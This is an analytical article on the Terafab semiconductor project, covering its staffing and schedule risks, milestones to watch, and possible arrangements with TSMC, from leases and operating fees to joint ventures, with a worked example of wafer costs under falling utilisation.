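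Experienced people will be harder to get. In June 2026 Tesla hired Gary Jiang as director of Terafab. He had spent 17 years at Intel, where he ran tool installation and the ramp for 18A. He also needs a team that has done this work before. TSMC had to send technicians from Taiwan to rescue its schedule in Arizona, and Terafab has no older fab to borrow technicians from. Austin has many chip workers, but they would have to move because it is too far from Terafab to commute daily.

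The newsletter Capefearadvisors argued in July that Terafab needed Intel, which was willing to license its newest process and employed the engineers who knew how to run it. It dismissed TSMC as an alternative because TSMC sells wafers and guards its process. That dismissal is now out of date, because by October TSMC was discussing a role in the project. TSMC could supply both the process and the engineers, but only on the condition that it run the fab.

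Developing a process without either company would take far longer. TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a new node, even with its experience and thousands of engineers. The research fab could help Musk's staff learn, but it will still be starting up when Terafab needs trained people.

### Whether money and speed can make up for inexperience

The project could fall behind schedule even if every part of it is feasible. To meet the schedule, SpaceX needs permits, a finished cleanroom, tools, trained staff and a mature process at about the same time. If each of the five had an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, all five would be ready only about a third of the time, and 80% is generous for several of them. The binding obligations are also so small that Musk could scale the project back cheaply after the first setbacks.

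Even if Terafab succeeds as a factory, it could also be too late for the business that is supposed to pay for it. Capefearadvisors argues that the high revenue forecasts for SpaceX in 2030 need the fab's chips by about 2029, when the state filings show only the first phase built. The larger phases arrive between 2032 and 2037.

Supporters can reply that Musk could benefit without matching TSMC. Nvidia's gross margin is roughly 75%, so a chip that cost Musk two or three times as much to make as it costs Nvidia could still be cheaper than one he bought. His own companies would be the customers, so in the early years they could accept expensive or imperfect chips that a foundry's clients would refuse. He can also build quickly, as when Tesla's Shanghai car factory started production within a year of breaking ground in January 2019. If the chip shortage lasts into the 2030s, a fab that opens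 two or three years late would still be useful.

This is a good argument for trying, but it doesn't make the schedule more achievable. Lower costs help only if Tesla's own designs are good enough to replace Nvidia's. Poor yields would also leave Musk short of chips, however much he could afford to pay for each. In Shanghai, Tesla was making a car it already built in California and could draw on an existing process and experienced managers, so that example supports bringing in an experienced partner.

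The sceptics are probably right to doubt the 2028 date, but enough money and persistence can probably get chips out of the plant eventually, as supporters argue. If Intel commits its process and a large team of engineers, useful output in 2030 or 2031 seems plausible. Without such help from Intel or TSMC, the mid-2030s is a more realistic guess, and Musk might well give up before then.

### Milestones to watch

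The first test is whether SpaceX follows its permits with construction. To have any chance of making chips in 2028, it would need large foundations in place by about mid-2027 and a cleanroom ready for tools by early 2028. The county agreement is a weaker test. If SpaceX leaves before 1 June 2027, it doesn't owe that year's $20 million, so staying past that date would show slightly more commitment, though the sum is too small to prove much.

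A signed process licence would matter more than either. If Terafab still has none by the end of 2027, it would be equipping a fab without knowing exactly which tools it needs. Tool orders would also be informative, but they may be hard to see because suppliers often don't name their customers.

The research fab should provide the earliest evidence of Tesla's chipmaking skill. If Tesla can install its tools in 2027 and make working test chips by mid-2028, the supporters' case becomes much stronger. Test chips usually include large blocks of memory cells, which engineers use to locate defects, so Tesla could publish a defect density long before it had a product to sell. That figure would be much better evidence of yield than a photograph of a first wafer.

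Tesla's chip purchases will eventually be the best guide to whether Terafab works. Tesla's contract with Samsung runs through 2033, and Tesla will know the cost and yield of chips from both Samsung and Terafab. Moving large orders from Samsung's fab in Taylor to Terafab in Grimes County would show that Terafab is working.

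## Which agreements could satisfy both sides?

TSMC and Musk could both keep to their public statements if each ran its own production lines. TSMC could rent a hall at Terafab, build its own plant in Texas with Musk's companies as committed customers, or sell them more chips. If TSMC ran Terafab, for a fee or through a joint venture, Musk would have to give up running it and modifying its machines.

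### Six possible arrangements

黃 reports that Wei did not rule out a joint venture when an analyst raised the idea in October. Wei's operating condition also allows other arrangements. The table compares six possibilities, using "Musk" to mean SpaceX, Tesla or both.

| Arrangement | Owner of building and tools | Process know-how | Who runs the line | Who gets the output | Who loses if demand falls |
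|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC rents part of Terafab | Musk owns the building, TSMC the tools | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC's customers, including Musk if the lease reserves a share | TSMC, and Musk if TSMC leaves |
| TSMC runs Musk's fab for a fee | Musk | TSMC | TSMC | Musk | Musk |
| Joint venture under TSMC's control | The venture | TSMC | TSMC | Depends on the contract | Both, usually by shareholding |
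| Separate TSMC plant with Musk as committed customer | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | Musk up to the commitment, then others | Musk up to the commitment, then TSMC |
| Supply contract with prepayment | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | Musk gets the wafers he reserved | Mostly TSMC, unless Musk must pay for a minimum |
| No agreement | Each owns its own fabs | TSMC, and probably Intel at Terafab | Each runs its own | Each decides | Each bears its own |

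The next table tests them against the two men's demands.

| Arrangement | TSMC runs the fab it joins | Musk builds Terafab | Musk runs and modifies Terafab |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC rents part | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside TSMC's part |
| TSMC runs it for a fee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joint venture | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Separate TSMC plant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No agreement | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |

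Renting passes only if Wei's condition covers just the lines that TSMC uses, as seems most likely.

The tables leave out a licence that would let Musk's staff run TSMC's process, because it would breach Wei's condition. Intel has chosen this kind of licence. TechSoda's *Terafab Partnership* argues that licensing its technology to Terafab is a bigger strategic win for Intel than acting as a foundry. That may be right for Intel, which has few outside customers, but TSMC can already sell nearly all the leading-edge wafers it makes.

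### Keeping the two operations apart

Renting part of Terafab to TSMC is closest to what Musk has already offered. But if TSMC brought its own tools, it would still pay about 60% of the cost of a similar fab, because tools account for $14 billion of the $22.6 billion planned cost in its Brazos County plan.

The lease would also have to specify who gets the chips. One compromise would give Musk's companies the right to buy, say, half of the output at TSMC's normal prices and let TSMC sell the rest. Musk would get less capacity for his own chips than he wants, and TSMC would lose some freedom to choose its customers.

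TSMC would need strong protection as a tenant, because it can't easily move a working fab. SpaceX plans to generate the site's power itself. If SpaceX abandoned Terafab after the first phase, TSMC would need the right to take over the power and water systems. TSMC would also want a lease of at least 20 years, since a fab can stay useful long after its first tools are fully depreciated.

A separate TSMC plant would avoid most of these problems. Committed customers matter to Wei when he chooses a site. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 he said TSMC had no plans for a fab in the Gulf because it had no customer there. Texas has Musk's companies, which seem willing to commit. HardverFokusz.hu's *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (2026), a brief summary of Culpan's report, reports that Terafab was offering TSMC financing, an equity stake and fixed purchase agreements in return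 for new capacity. This account is second-hand, but the offer resembles the purchase guarantee Musk said he had already offered his suppliers.

The drawback for Musk is that TSMC doesn't plan to start production in Brazos County until 2031, and a purchase commitment can't make up for machines and staff that TSMC doesn't have. He would keep full control of Terafab but would need another source of chips until production starts.

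An ordinary supply contract could start sooner if TSMC had spare wafer capacity. The customer pays in advance, TSMC reserves capacity, and the payment counts towards later orders. TSMC took such prepayments during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022. Musk's companies already buy from TSMC, which is due to make its version of Tesla's AI5 chip in Arizona, according to a post on the SemiWiki forum.

Musk has said that Terafab would not exist if TSMC could meet his demand, so enough wafers might satisfy him. But in 2026 TSMC could give him many more only by cutting other customers' supply. A prepayment would mainly help fund capacity two or three years away, and TSMC already has plenty of cash for that. A promise to pay for a minimum number of wafers would be worth more to TSMC, because it would shift some of the risk of a slump to Musk.

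Chipmakers have enforced customers' promises to buy wafers. In 2012 AMD wanted far fewer wafers than it had agreed to buy from GlobalFoundries and agreed to pay $320 million to reduce its commitment.

If the talks fail, Musk can still build Terafab with Intel's process and buy chips from TSMC. He said in April that SpaceX and Tesla would always be major TSMC customers and were "not competitors in the normal sense of the word", according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk wants to move at 'light speed' on the Terafab project*. So TSMC would probably keep his orders even without a Terafab deal.

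### TSMC as the operator of Musk's fab

If TSMC ran a fab for a fee, the arrangement would resemble the one used by many hotels. An investor owns the building, while a hotel chain supplies the name, managers and methods. The chain earns a fee, and the owner takes most of the profit or loss.

SpaceX could probably afford to be the owner. It spent $15.83 billion on AI computing in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Duprey. The tools in TSMC's Brazos plan would cost less than that.

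Duprey argues that running the fab would protect TSMC's margins from the high cost of American plants, but who owns the fab probably matters more than who runs it. If Musk's companies owned the tools, they would bear the depreciation, which is usually the largest cost of a new fab. TSMC could then earn a fee for running the fab with little of its own money at risk. If TSMC owned the fab, it would bear the depreciation even if it also ran the fab.

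The contract would have to reward good yields. If Musk's companies paid all of TSMC's costs plus a fixed fee, TSMC would earn the same from a wafer with 20 working chips as from one with 50. A payment for each working chip would give TSMC a reason to raise yields. However, TSMC would then want control over which chips the fab made and how often their designs changed, because both affect yield.

Musk could keep some influence over the machines by moving his experiments to the research fab in Austin, which would remain his under any of these deals. His team hopes to finish a first test chip in May or June 2027, 凤凰网 reports. If his engineers made an etching machine faster in Austin, they could give TSMC the results. TSMC could try the change on a spare machine and adopt it only if yields didn't fall. That would satisfy Wei, but Musk would have to accept that TSMC could reject the change.

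TSMC could run Terafab for a fixed period, for example ten years, and then hand it over to Musk's staff, as companies that build power plants and toll roads sometimes do for the owners. By then the manufacturing process would be several generations old, and most of its secrets would matter less. The arrangement would suit Musk only if he still wanted a fab for older chips.

### Joint ventures in Kumamoto and Dresden

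TSMC has accepted customers as part-owners of its ventures in Japan and Germany. The table gives the ownership shares it announced for Kumamoto in February 2024 and for Dresden in August 2023.

| | Kumamoto, Japan | Dresden, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's share | 86.5% | 70% |
| Partners' shares | Sony 6%, Denso 5.5%, Toyota 2% | Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each |
| Planned investment | More than $20 billion for two fabs | More than €10 billion |
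| Government support | Up to about ¥1.2 trillion | Up to €5 billion |
| Who runs the fabs | TSMC | TSMC |

The partners are customers or, like Toyota, companies that need the chips in their products. Investing gets them a closer relationship with TSMC and a say as shareholders, but not the right to run the production line. They don't get all the chips either. When the European Commission approved Germany's subsidy in 2024, it said the Dresden fab would take orders from any customer, not just its owners.

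TSMC expected to invest up to about €3.5 billion in the Dresden fab for a 70% stake. At the same price per share, each 10% stake costs about €500 million. Loans and subsidies cover much of the rest of the €10 billion cost, so three customers could buy in for a fairly small sum.

Musk would bring much more money. If SpaceX paid for most of a $16.8 billion first phase, it would probably not accept only 30% of the shares. The partners could give SpaceX most of the shares and either give TSMC a long contract to run the fab or give TSMC's shares extra votes on technical matters. Wei is willing to discuss ownership, so either arrangement could work, but both would depart from the Kumamoto and Dresden model, in which TSMC runs the fabs and holds a large majority of the shares.

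Both ventures started with older processes, but TSMC now plans to make 3 nm chips at its second Kumamoto fab from 2028. Having minority shareholders who buy chips evidently doesn't stop TSMC from using a fairly new process. However, none of those shareholders is trying to become a leading-edge chipmaker or working with Intel on a fab next door.

### Fabs that TSMC did not control

TSMC has accepted less than a majority stake in a fab, but only for older processes. In 1999 it bought 30% of Acer's struggling memory-chip company in Taiwan, took over its management and began converting the fab to foundry work. A year later it absorbed the whole company. TSMC was able to run the fab with a minority stake, but the deal was a step towards a takeover, which Musk would not want.

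A Singapore venture called SSMC has lasted much longer. TSMC founded it in 1999 with Philips and a Singapore government investment company, and supplied process technology but held only 32%. TSMC now owns 38.8%, and NXP, the former chip business of Philips, owns the rest. SSMC has its own management, so TSMC has shared a process with a fab it neither controls nor runs. By contrast, TSMC held 57% of its joint-venture fab in Washington State when that fab opened.

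TSMC does not appear to have run a leading-edge fab that another company controlled. It looked as if it might in March 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that TSMC had pitched a joint venture to Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Other press reports said that the venture would run Intel's factories and that TSMC would own no more than half of the venture.

On TSMC's earnings call the following month, Wei denied that the company was discussing any joint venture, technology licence or technology transfer with other companies. His denial makes the reports poor evidence that TSMC would accept such a deal, but he didn't rule out future ventures. TSMC was already in the Kumamoto and Dresden ventures, and Wei has since talked openly about Terafab, so the 2025 statement probably has little bearing on these talks.

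### Who pays when use falls from 90% to 60%

Suppose Musk's companies pay $12 billion for a fab that can process 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, and TSMC runs it. Of that, $8 billion goes to tools that last five years and $4 billion to a building that lasts 20. Spread evenly over those lifetimes, the cost is $1.8 billion a year. Staff and maintenance add $360 million, for a total of $2.16 billion a year, however many wafers the fab processes. Silicon, chemicals and other materials cost another $3,000 per wafer.

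Cost per wafer = ($2.16 billion ÷ wafers processed in a year) + $3,000

| | 90% use | 60% use |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 216,000 | 144,000 |
| Fixed cost per wafer | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Materials per wafer | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total cost per wafer | $13,000 | $18,000 |

These numbers are assumed and exclude interest and TSMC's fee. When output falls by a third, the cost per wafer rises by 38%. Someone still has to pay the $720 million of annual fixed costs that the 72,000 missing wafers would have covered.

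If TSMC runs the fab for a fixed fee, Musk's companies pay the whole $720 million. They own a fab bigger than they need, while TSMC earns the same as before.

Suppose TSMC owns an identical fab and Musk's companies commit to buying 180,000 wafers a year, or 75% of its capacity. They take only 144,000, and nobody buys the rest. If the contract makes them pay the fixed costs of the 36,000 wafers they committed to but didn't buy, they owe $360 million. TSMC loses another $360 million on the 36,000 wafers it had hoped to sell beyond the commitment. In a joint venture without purchase commitments, owned 70% by TSMC and 30% by its partners as in Dresden, TSMC would bear $504 million of the $720 million loss and its partners $216 million.

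SSMC's owners, TSMC and NXP, have a similar agreement. Together they must buy at least 70% of the fab's capacity, though TSMC alone need not buy more than 28%. If either company breaks its commitment and too little of the fab's capacity is used, that company must compensate SSMC for the costs it can't avoid.

TSMC could also use any capacity Musk didn't need to make chips for other customers. If his demand fell but theirs didn't, Nvidia or AMD might take the spare wafers at a TSMC plant, and nobody would lose much. At a fab that TSMC ran for Musk, this would work only if the contract let TSMC sell to others and those customers trusted the arrangement. Musk might well agree, because he would earn some income from a line that would otherwise be idle.

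A fee would have to be high to attract TSMC, even though Musk's companies would take nearly all the risk. At TSMC's third-quarter gross margin of 66.4%, a wafer that cost $13,000 to make would sell for about $39,000, a gross profit of more than $25,000. A fee of $5,000 per wafer would be about a fifth of that. TSMC would not have to invest $12 billion to earn the fee, so it could still get a good return on its money. But if TSMC's main shortage is experienced engineers, it will compare the fee with what those engineers could earn for it in Arizona.
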